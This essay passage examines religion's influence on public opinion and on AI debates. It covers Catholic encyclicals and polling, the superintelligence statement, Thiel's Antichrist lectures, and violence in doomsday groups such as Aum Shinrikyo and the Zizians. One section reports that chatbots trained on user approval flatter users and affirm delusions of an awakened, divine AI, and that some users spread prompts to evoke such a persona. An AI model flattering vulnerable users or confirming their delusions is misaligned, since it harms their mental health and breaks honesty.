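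Wald's best evidence that the bishops had some influence is that Catholics with strong ties to the church responded most. In earlier decades, devout Catholics tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. This pattern reversed just after the bishops spoke, which a change in the national mood would not easily explain.

In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), Jim Castelli, who had written a book about the bishops' letter, claimed it had a larger effect. Gallup had found that between 70% and 84% of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze from 1982 to 1984, while a University of Notre Dame study at the height of the publicity found 92%. Castelli credited the letter with the difference. But the Notre Dame researchers surveyed parish members, who were probably closer to the bishops already. Castelli also said that bishops often take positions most American Catholics already hold, and that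 Catholics had been mostly doves since 1966, which would have left few Catholics for the bishops to persuade.

Fewer than a third of Catholics said they knew of the letter four years later. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit. In a 1989 survey, 28% of Catholics had heard their priest speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had received guidance on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference had distributed information but given parishes no programme for discussing it.

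Hardly any sustained preaching took place, so the 1983 letter is a better test of what a single announcement can do. Such an announcement seems able to move committed members for a year or so. The bishops' authority may not have added much. Wald cites two studies in which people were no more likely to accept the letter's message when they knew it came from bishops.

### Pope Francis and the climate

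Pope Francis had a larger but more divided audience than the American bishops. On 18 June 2015 he published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment. An encyclical is a pope's teaching letter to the whole church, which faithful Catholics are expected to take seriously. Francis wrote that scientists had reached a solid consensus on global warming and that protecting the Earth was a religious duty. Shortly before its publication, 62% of Catholic Democrats believed that humans were warming the planet, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

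Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used a panel, meaning that the same people answered questions twice, in March and October 2015. They compared Catholics who went to church at least once a week with everyone else and looked for three changes:

- **Support for action.** Weekly churchgoers became more likely than others to want Congress, the president, companies and citizens to do more about warming. This result was statistically significant.
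- **Religious importance.** They also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard (p = 0.067).
- **Belief in the facts.** Among people who had doubted that the planet was warming, weekly churchgoers moved further towards believing it. This result missed the standard too (p = 0.079).

A panel is much better evidence than two separate polls, because the change can't come from a different mix of participants. But it can't isolate the encyclical's effect, because Francis visited the United States and addressed Congress in September, and the October answers reflect that visit too. People outside the church also heard about the encyclical, and if it changed their views, the comparison would understate its effect.

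Schonfeld and Winter-Levy then found that support for climate action rose with people's certainty that the planet was warming, and much less with their belief that warming was a religious issue. This suggests that churches can motivate people more by vouching for the facts than by making survival sacred. But people's certainty and their support changed over the same months, so the panel can't show that one caused the other.

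#### People who heard the news

Another research team telephoned 2,755 Americans, half just before the encyclical came out and half in the two weeks afterwards. They found no general shift in opinion. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried about the climate than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern.

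That could mean that Francis drove people apart, or only that people with strong opinions follow the news more closely. To find out, the researchers interviewed 602 people both before and after the release. Of these, 175 first heard about the encyclical between the two interviews, and their views on climate change did not become significantly more polarised. A group this small could hide a small effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that the encyclical backfired.

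Politics had a clearer influence on what people thought of Francis. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) summarises a later analysis of the panel, in which liberal views strengthened the Pope's credibility on climate change and conservative views weakened it. People then accepted or rejected his message according to how credible they found him. A conservative Catholic could keep both her religion and her politics by deciding that popes know about theology but not about climate. Several Catholic Republican politicians had publicly drawn this distinction before the encyclical appeared.

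#### Experiments with a pope

Experimenters can randomly assign who hears from the Pope, so their results don't depend on who follows the news. In a national experiment with 1,212 adults, a brief reminder of Pope Francis made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. It also made Democrats feel more personally responsible for climate change.

*The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change* reported an experiment in which 415 people read a news story about either climate change or poverty, with or without the Pope in it. Including the Pope increased support for climate policy among Catholic Democrats but reduced it among Catholic independents. Each of the four versions had only about 104 readers, and far fewer of those were Catholic independents, so the result for that group may not be reliable.

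The results for Republicans in the first experiment seem to contradict those for conservatives in the telephone survey. They may differ because the experimenters showed people the Pope without his critics, while conservatives at home also heard radio hosts and columnists attacking him. A religious leader's message probably works best on people who hear it before their own party's reply.

Most people did not hear it from a priest. In a July 2015 survey, 40% of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass:

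0.40 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

That is about 9% of Catholics, close to the 10% in Richmond who had learned of the nuclear letter from the pulpit 32 years earlier. In both cases the church's leaders spoke clearly about the issue, but local clergy mostly did not discuss it.

### Magnifica Humanitas

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), which is about AI. He chose his name in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote about the treatment of workers during the Industrial Revolution. According to Wikipedia's article on the encyclical, he presented the document himself, which most popes have left to cardinals.

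Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel tried to reach heaven without God, while the prophet Nehemiah brought people together to rebuild Jerusalem. Leo asks people to choose which of these projects AI will serve, rather than to reject AI. CBS News' *Pope Leo calls for "disarming" of AI in technology-focused encyclical* (2026) reports that he warned of a race for ever more powerful algorithms, driven by commercial and geopolitical ambition. He also wrote that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

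Pope Leo's view of human nature is hard to reconcile with transhumanism. Weirton Daily Times' *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He also asked people to accept human limits and weakness instead of treating them as errors to correct, as Fedorov treated death. Leo's church also hopes for victory over death, but expects God to bring it about.

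The Vatican has ruled out worshipping AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note published by two of its departments in January 2025, calls it idolatry to put something humans have made in the place of God, so a Catholic could not consistently join Levandowski's AI church.

Most of the dangers that journalists highlighted in the encyclical are less severe than extinction. They include unemployment, inequality, the power of technology companies, and weapons that choose their own targets. A Catholic who wanted to prevent them would support many of the same laws as someone who fears superintelligence, but might be satisfied with a fair and well-regulated AI even if it was impossible to control.

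Some critics thought Leo was too soft on AI, and others thought he was too alarmed by it. The Week's *AI* quotes Matthew Walther of *The New York Times*, who thought the lesson of Babel was simply not to build the tower, and that the Pope should have said the same about AI. Barton Swaim of *The Wall Street Journal* called Leo a "doomer" and considered demands for regulation incoherent and dangerous, because nobody yet understands the moral importance of AI.

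#### Agreement with the Pope

The encyclical spread well beyond the church. In AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026), a 27-year-old comedian said that people had been looking for a response to AI and that Leo was the first world leader she had seen respond in such a major way. The owner of an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers praised him while noting that they were not Catholic. Three months after publication, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had also endorsed it, as McLellan reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026).

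But many of these people already agreed with him. In June 2025, almost a year before the encyclical, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. The pope's popularity therefore doesn't measure how many people he persuaded.

The polls taken before and after Pope Leo XIV's AI encyclical measured his popularity rather than opinions about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025), 44% of Americans and 65% of Catholics viewed him favourably shortly after his election, while 46% of Americans didn't know enough to say. An Economist/YouGov poll that began four days after the encyclical came out put him 54 points ahead of President Donald Trump in net favourability (the share of people who like someone minus the share who don't),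 according to National Catholic Reporter's *Poll finds pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (2026). To measure Leo's influence, researchers would need to question the same people about AI before and after the encyclical, and compare weekly churchgoers with everyone else.

Leo may have a larger effect than Francis did. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026) argues that Leo wrote while most people were only beginning to think about AI, before opposing opinions had hardened. When Francis wrote, American views on the climate had been dividing along party lines for more than a decade. But easily formed opinions can also fade easily, as they did after 1983. AI may also become a partisan issue before long, because Leo has repeatedly clashed with the Trump administration over its war with Iran. Republicans who dislike him for that could discount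 his views on AI, much as conservatives discounted Francis on the climate.

### Religious leaders and the campaign against superintelligence

Some religious leaders have made more specific demands than Leo. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote the president an open letter. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders and Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. They wanted America to develop AI quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not to build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. This position is easier for a Republican president to accept than a general slowdown, because it lets most of the industry carry on.

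That September, the Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after one of Francis's encyclicals, helped to organise a meeting in Rome on human fraternity. A group of scientists and other thinkers there issued a joint appeal on AI, arguing that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public has clearly consented. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

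The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, made almost the same demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Vatican on AI, as well as evangelical leaders, computer scientists, retired generals and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

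The Future of Life Institute, a secular non-profit that works on extinction risks, organised this statement. The institute received its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It has offered grants for religious projects on the race to build AGI. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, also signed the Rome appeal, which helps explain why the two demands are so similar.

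Friars and pastors can sincerely join a campaign that secular people designed, but its origin affects how well these alliances support Bainbridge's view that only a religion could supply the motivation for humanity's largest tasks. Here a small secular organisation already had the motivation and wanted the churches' credibility and members. In 1983, by contrast, bishops wrote the letter themselves.

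The institute also paid for a poll of 2,000 American adults, published with the statement. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The religious leaders therefore don't have to persuade most of the public to be cautious, but they would have to persuade people to care enough to write to a senator or change their vote.

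### Meetings with the companies

Religious leaders have also tried to influence AI companies directly. Since the mid-2010s, the Vatican has hosted the Minerva Dialogues, private meetings between church officials and people from Silicon Valley. In February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of principles such as transparency and impartiality. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign, and leaders of other religions signed later. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah attended when Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*.

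Critics object that such meetings give a company approval it has not earned. A photograph with a cardinal reassures customers and lawmakers, while principles like "transparency" are so broad that hardly any product would violate them. The Rome Call has no inspectors or penalties. Microsoft signed it and then invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI, one of the companies racing to build AGI. The Rome Call did not forbid this investment, which is a good reason to doubt that it restrains anyone.

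Defenders of cooperation with companies argue that people who refuse to talk to engineers will misunderstand the technology and influence nobody. The 1983 letter offers some support for this. The bishops who drafted it heard from Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, among many others, and still opposed important parts of his policy. They could do this because they controlled the final text and Weinberger was not a signatory. But a document that companies sign as partners will usually contain only terms those companies accept.

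### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Some believers think that restraint is the greater danger. The best known is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. A Christian group for people in technology, the ACTS 17 Collective, hosted them, and journalists obtained recordings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

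1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI have made the end of the world a real possibility.
2. Frightened people will demand protection, and will want somebody to stop dangerous research everywhere.
3. Only a world government with enormous powers could do that.
4. Such a government would be a tyranny that nobody could escape, and the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end, could rule through it.

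Thiel linked this to a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety". He suggested that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

Apart from the references to the Antichrist, much of Thiel's argument is an ordinary one about existential risk. Bainbridge feared the same kind of world government. Bostrom has discussed global surveillance as a possible defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Thiel is right to ask who would control such a system, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence need to answer that question.

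The third step is the weakest, because governments have restricted nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals through treaties without creating a world state. Those treaties are imperfect, and AI might be harder to inspect than missiles. But training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to detect than what a scientist is thinking. Even a strict treaty on large computing centres would leave nearly all scientific research unrestricted.

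Theologians have other objections to Thiel's interpretation. The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the first and second letters of John, where it refers to people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. According to these letters, many had already come. Christians arrived at the idea of a single world ruler by combining these verses with passages from Daniel, Thessalonians and Revelation. The interpretation has a long history, but Christians don't have to accept it.

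Thiel also drew on Carl Schmitt, a German legal thinker who believed that some power must hold back the Antichrist by preventing the world from uniting. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, whose work introduced Thiel to some of these ideas, had studied Schmitt as a warning. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, which shows that fear of a future tyrant can lead a person to serve one already in power. The columnist Ross Douthat raised a similar problem when he asked Thiel in an interview whether the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in might be what an Antichrist would need.

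Other believers have a gentler reason to build: they think people made in the image of a creator should create. Leo wrote in November 2025 that technological innovation can be a way to take part in God's creation. On this view, refusing to develop a medicine that AI could discover would also be a moral failure. Moore and Rodriguez try to leave room for this view in their letter.

### Different believers, different worries

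Religious people differ on these questions. Moore and Rodriguez have to persuade evangelicals. In Billet and colleagues' survey, evangelicals were especially likely to leave the end of the world to God, so they may be less inclined than others to see survival as a human responsibility.

Religious people are more united against transhumanism. In a 2016 Pew survey, the more religious Americans were, the more likely they were to say that implanting chips in healthy people's brains to improve their thinking would meddle with nature and cross a line. This fear differs from the fear of losing control of a machine. A preacher could easily stir up the first without doing anything about the second, and a law against brain implants would not slow the development of superintelligence.

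Even so, established churches can reach far more people than the new science-based groups can. About 50 million American adults are Catholic. If only 9% of them heard about *Magnifica Humanitas* at Mass, the same share as for *Laudato Si'*, that would be about 4.5 million people, roughly 3,500 times the membership of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Leo would not need to convert them first, and the church already has buildings and clergy in nearly every country that might build a dangerous AI.

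The new groups hold their members' attention better than established religions do. People join them because they care about future technology, and they talk about it whenever they meet, while a Catholic may hear one sermon on AI and then nothing for a year. Bishops could narrow this gap with little effort by giving priests material to use and asking parishes to return to the subject, which the American bishops failed to do in 1983. But this would help people who want to restrain AI. If a movement wanted to merge humanity with machines, as Goertzel and Prisco do, the largest Christian church in the world would teach against it.

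## Violence and breakdown in movements that expect the end

People who believe the world is about to end, and that only their group can save it, may decide ordinary laws no longer apply to them. A religion meant to protect humanity from dangerous technology could then add to the danger. De Garis imagined this in *The Artilect War*, and a real religious movement has recruited scientists and used their skills to kill.

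### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in the 1980s. A 2015 essay in Fair Observer describes the movement as peaceful at first. Asahara taught that materialism was leading the world to catastrophe by the end of the century. He thought Aum could prevent it by training 30,000 advanced spiritual practitioners, which made the early movement avertive in Wessinger's terms.

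Many of Aum Shinrikyo's recruits were young professionals who wanted more meaning than their careers gave them. One member, Ikuo Hayashi, was a senior heart specialist. Another, Fumihiro Joyu, had worked on AI for Japan's space programme, according to *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999). Olson, a terrorism consultant, found that the group was good at attracting scientists and engineers, though most were inexperienced.

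Asahara combined Buddhism and Hinduism with Christian prophecy, the predictions of Nostradamus and the fear of nuclear war, a constant theme of Japanese popular culture. He predicted a global war that only his followers would survive. Aum also drew on science fiction. The journalists David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall reported in *The Cult at the End of the World* (1996) that its chief scientist, Hideo Murai, saw a model in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a group of scientists preserves knowledge through the fall of a galactic empire and for a time controls its neighbours through a religion of technology. Bainbridge also recommended science fiction as a source of doctrine, advice that could be dangerous if some founders followed it.

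#### From saving the world to attacking it

Aum had as many as 10,000 adherents at one stage, but only a few hundred gave up ordinary life to train full-time. If the number was 300, Aum had reached 1% of its target with about a decade left. Asahara blamed the public for rejecting the truth. Meanwhile, the group's leaders began to commit crimes:

1. In late 1988 a member died during a cold-water exercise. The leaders secretly cremated the body, because the news would have damaged Aum's reputation and its legal status as a religion.
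2. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped to hide the death, said he would go to the police. Other members killed him on Asahara's orders.
3. Asahara justified the killing by changing the meaning of *poa*, a Buddhist ritual that helps a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth. He now taught that an advanced practitioner could kill someone to stop him from earning a worse fate.
4. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working for the families of recruits, along with his wife and baby son. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to take part, because it meant he was spiritually advanced enough to save others.
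5. In the early 1990s the leaders decided that the American and Japanese governments were conspiring against them. They stopped trying to prevent the final war and began to welcome it.

According to Olson, some Japanese analysts trace Asahara's pursuit of weapons to the defeat of Aum's candidates in the February 1990 parliamentary election. The first murders happened before that election, so the defeat may explain why Asahara's plans grew but not why the killing started.

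In June 1994, Aum members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Their targets were three judges who seemed likely to rule against the group in a property dispute. On 20 March 1995, members released the same gas on five trains in the Tokyo subway. Olson counted 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, and the death toll has since risen to 14. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

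Scholars and officials disagree about the purpose of the subway attack. *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), a paper by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, presents it as an attempt to start a world war and fulfil Asahara's prophecy. In *Spectres and shadows*, Reader (2002) rejected the idea that Aum was trying to bring on a final war. Olson thought the attackers wanted to kill as many police officers as possible, because Aum had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings. If he was right, Aum's doctrine made mass murder acceptable to its leaders, but fear of exposure determined when they committed it. In that case, removing the prophecy of a final war from a movement's teaching would not be enough to make the movement safe.

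Scientific education did not protect Aum's recruits from these beliefs, and it gave the leaders abilities that other violent sects lacked. Buddhism's old rule against killing did not protect them either. About ten people carried out the subway attack, so the movement could have been dangerous even if nearly all its members were harmless.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are the violent group most closely connected with the fear of superintelligence. Jack LaSota, a trans woman who wrote online as Ziz, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s and joined the rationalist community there, but later turned against its main organisations. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat.

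News reports describe the people around LaSota as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths. The table draws on two 2026 WTOP News articles, *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* and *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*.

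| Date and place | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | A member of the group, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Two members face trial over the attack |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with murder in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | One member faces a charge of killing him |
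| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors want the death penalty |

In the Vermont case, prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire on border agents during a traffic stop. An agent fired back, wounding her and killing Bauckholt.

In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail and none of their cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. That November, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) reported that prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the deaths. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge and told a judge on 12 November that she wanted to represent herself. Ngo's hostile account, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to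 represent himself*, reports that Maryland suspended its separate case against her in August and that her co-defendant, Daniel Blank, is free.

#### Explanations from inside and outside

Some rationalists have partly blamed their own community. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. She told journalists in 2025 that people around her expected AI to bring either utopia or extinction, and she thought this all-or-nothing belief was already partway to a doomsday cult.

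Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of the group, pointed to their use of decision theory, the study of how to make choices. Some theorists argue that a person who never gives in to threats will receive fewer of them. By Taylor's account, the group concluded from such reasoning that it was reasonable to stop paying rent and to defend oneself against eviction. The theory works only if other people can predict how someone will respond. A landlord who has never heard of it will still ask for the rent, and refusing to back down then turns an ordinary dispute into a fight.

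Authorities describe LaSota as the leader of an extremist group. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Zajko has said the authorities arrested the three in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut. Courts have not yet tested these accounts.

Fear of AI does little to explain who died. The victims from outside the group were a landlord, a retirement-age couple at home and a border agent, none of whom built AI. The known quarrels were about rent and family. Zajko had been estranged from her parents, and hours before they died her mother had sent a message trying to make peace. Belief in an approaching catastrophe may still help explain why clever young people gave up careers and friends for a tiny group. The group formed among readers of Yudkowsky's warning about cults, so the warning alone was not enough to protect them.

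### Users who believe they have awakened a god

Since 2025, journalists have documented a kind of belief that can form without a group. After weeks of talking to a chatbot, a person decides that it has become conscious or divine and has chosen them for a mission. Miles Klee of *Rolling Stone* interviewed the partners and relatives of such people in May 2025. One woman said that ChatGPT had called her husband the "spark bearer" who brought it to life.

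*The New York Times* reported in June 2025 on Alexander Taylor, a Florida man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He came to believe that a being named Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot him dead after he ran at them with a knife.

Chatbots encourage such beliefs partly because companies train them on users' approval, which rewards agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because the update had made it too flattering. Friends will probably object if a man says he has awakened a god, but a flattering chatbot may agree with him at any hour. These beliefs can also spread from private conversations to strangers. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 Less Wrong essay by Adele Lopez, collects posts in which users shared text meant to bring out the same "awakened" character in other people's chatbots.

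OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

We cannot tell from this figure how many of them had religious delusions or how many would have been ill without a chatbot. A group of that size would include many people with such illnesses anyway.

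#### The Church of Molt

In January 2026, software agents appeared to found a religion. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had just opened, and one user reported that his agent had invented a faith called Crustafarianism while he slept. The agent also built a website for its Church of Molt, and other agents contributed verses. The name is a joke about the lobster mascot of OpenClaw, the software that ran many of the agents. One tenet, "Memory is sacred", fits the agents' tendency to lose track of long conversations.

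It is hard to say how much of this the agents did unprompted. Their owners could tell them what to post, and people could pose as agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Language models are also trained on a great deal of scripture and many parodies of it, so an agent told to start a religion would produce much the same result. Nobody has shown that the church harmed anyone or that it has a human congregation.

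Crustafarianism and the belief in awakened chatbots are reactions to machines that people already use. The "spark bearer" was interpreting a conversation he had just had, while someone who fears superintelligence is predicting what a future system will do. The believers in these reports mostly thought that a friendly mind had already arrived, and human extinction played little part in their beliefs. Their experience still strengthens the worry that members of a church like Way of the Future would believe whatever their machine told them.

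### What happens when the end doesn't come

A movement that names a date for catastrophe will probably be wrong at least once. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, suggests that being wrong would make its members more committed. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue believers in flying saucers.

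No saucers came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The psychologists reported that believers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. They argued that people who have given up a lot for a belief and have friends who share it can reduce the discomfort of being wrong by persuading others that they were right. Festinger developed the idea into his theory of cognitive dissonance.

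Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with newly opened files from Festinger's archive and found that its main claims were false:

- The group sought converts before the date. Charles Laughead, Martin's chief supporter, wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers, and a magazine printed his warning. The researchers' own notes describe him and another believer working hard to convert five visiting boys.
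- Belief in the prophecy did not last. The group broke up, and Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and none of them defends the prediction.
- The researchers influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers thought that Riecken had special spiritual status, and he played along. On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first explanation, left the house, and came back declaring that his doubts had gone. She then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

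The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group's membership. It also quotes Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, who thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that they had believed in aliens before the prophecy, and that the book was about whether people keep believing the specific prediction that failed. Gulyas also doubted that a flawed study undermines the whole theory of cognitive dissonance, which is fair, because the theory has since rested on many laboratory experiments.

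Other research supports Kelly more than the book. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not happen found no burst of recruiting, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), the historian J. Gordon Melton drew on several cases to argue that groups usually survive such failures. Kelly checked five of those cases and found that two groups had fallen apart at once, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what became of another. Groups that survive, such as the Seventh-day Adventists, are also easier for historians to find than groups that dissolved and left little behind.

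A movement that predicted an AI catastrophe by a given year would therefore be more likely to shrink than to grow if nothing happened, but its members could still suffer. Laughead lost his job at a university clinic shortly before the predicted flood, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter after relatives accused him of insanity. Violence can also follow a failed date. The leaders of a Ugandan movement told followers that the world would end with the year 1999, and hundreds of followers died in a fire and in earlier killings that came to light in March 2000. Some investigators thought members had started asking for their property back.

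### What case reports can and cannot show

Case reports can show that harm is possible. Aum proved that a religious group with educated members could build weapons meant for mass killing, which many people had doubted. But counting such reports cannot establish how often these groups cause harm, because peaceful groups like Terasem seldom make the news.

*Doomsday Religious Movements* cites an estimate that in 1999 there were 1,200 active cults in the world, about 400 of which expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. If the Ugandan movement was one of the 400 and the only one to kill, the rate of violence was

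1 ÷ 400 = 0.25%

Nobody followed the 400 groups, though, and the paper does not explain who counted them or how. Killings and suicides with few deaths may also have gone unnoticed. The true rate could be several times higher, or lower if there were more groups than estimated.

Even a reliable estimate that violence is rare in these movements would not show that a new one is safe. Most of these groups had no dangerous technology, while a science-based religion would deliberately recruit people who work on it. The harm from one group could then outweigh the good done by hundreds of others.

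The cases also can't establish causes on their own. Suppose an investigator studies ten violent groups and finds that all ten lived apart from society under a powerful leader. Many monks also live this way, peacefully, while awaiting Christ's return. The investigator would have to study peaceful groups in the same way to learn whether isolation predicts violence.

### Warning signs and safeguards

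With that caution, the cases agree on three signs of danger.

- **Members lose touch with outsiders.** Aum's most devoted followers lived in communes and broke with their families. LaSota, Zajko and Blank were living in box trucks when police found them. The chatbot users in news reports spent long hours alone with the machine.
- **Nobody can correct the source of the teaching.** Aum's leaders killed a man who wanted to report them. A flattering chatbot doesn't punish disagreement, but its user can get agreement whenever he wants it.
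- **The stakes seem high enough to excuse anything.** Asahara's followers thought that they were saving souls from ages in hell. A movement that believes it is preventing human extinction could reason in the same way, whether or not it believes in souls.

The Canadian paper adds some later signs: more illegal activity, more violent talk, a struggle over leadership, and public humiliation. It applies them to the Order of the Solar Temple, whose members expected an ecological apocalypse. The order had faced arrests, near bankruptcy, bad publicity and a leader's illness before 48 people died in Switzerland and five in Quebec in 1994. The paper bases this checklist on published accounts and does not test it on other groups.

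There is even less evidence for safeguards. A member's refusal to obey worked at least once. Shortly before the subway attack, Aum planned another attack in a Tokyo station, and Olson reports that it failed because the member responsible left out the poison. Movements could make refusal easier by letting members keep outside jobs, homes and friends, so that they would not lose everything by leaving. They could also give members a way to report crimes to someone the leader does not control. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody has compared groups that adopted them with groups that did not.

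It is hard for police to know when to act. The Canadian paper warns that hasty action can confirm a group's belief that its enemies are coming. In 1993, 76 members of the Branch Davidians, a sect that expected the end, died in a fire during an FBI assault near Waco, Texas. Three years later, the FBI consulted scholars of religion and waited out an 81-day standoff with the Montana Freemen, which ended without a death. But Japanese police had been reluctant to investigate Aum because it was a registered religion, and the group used the time to prepare its attacks. Waiting seems wiser when an armed group is already surrounded than when it is still making weapons.

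Chatbot companies can test their safeguards more easily. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that changes to its model had cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. But it measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether fewer users came to harm.
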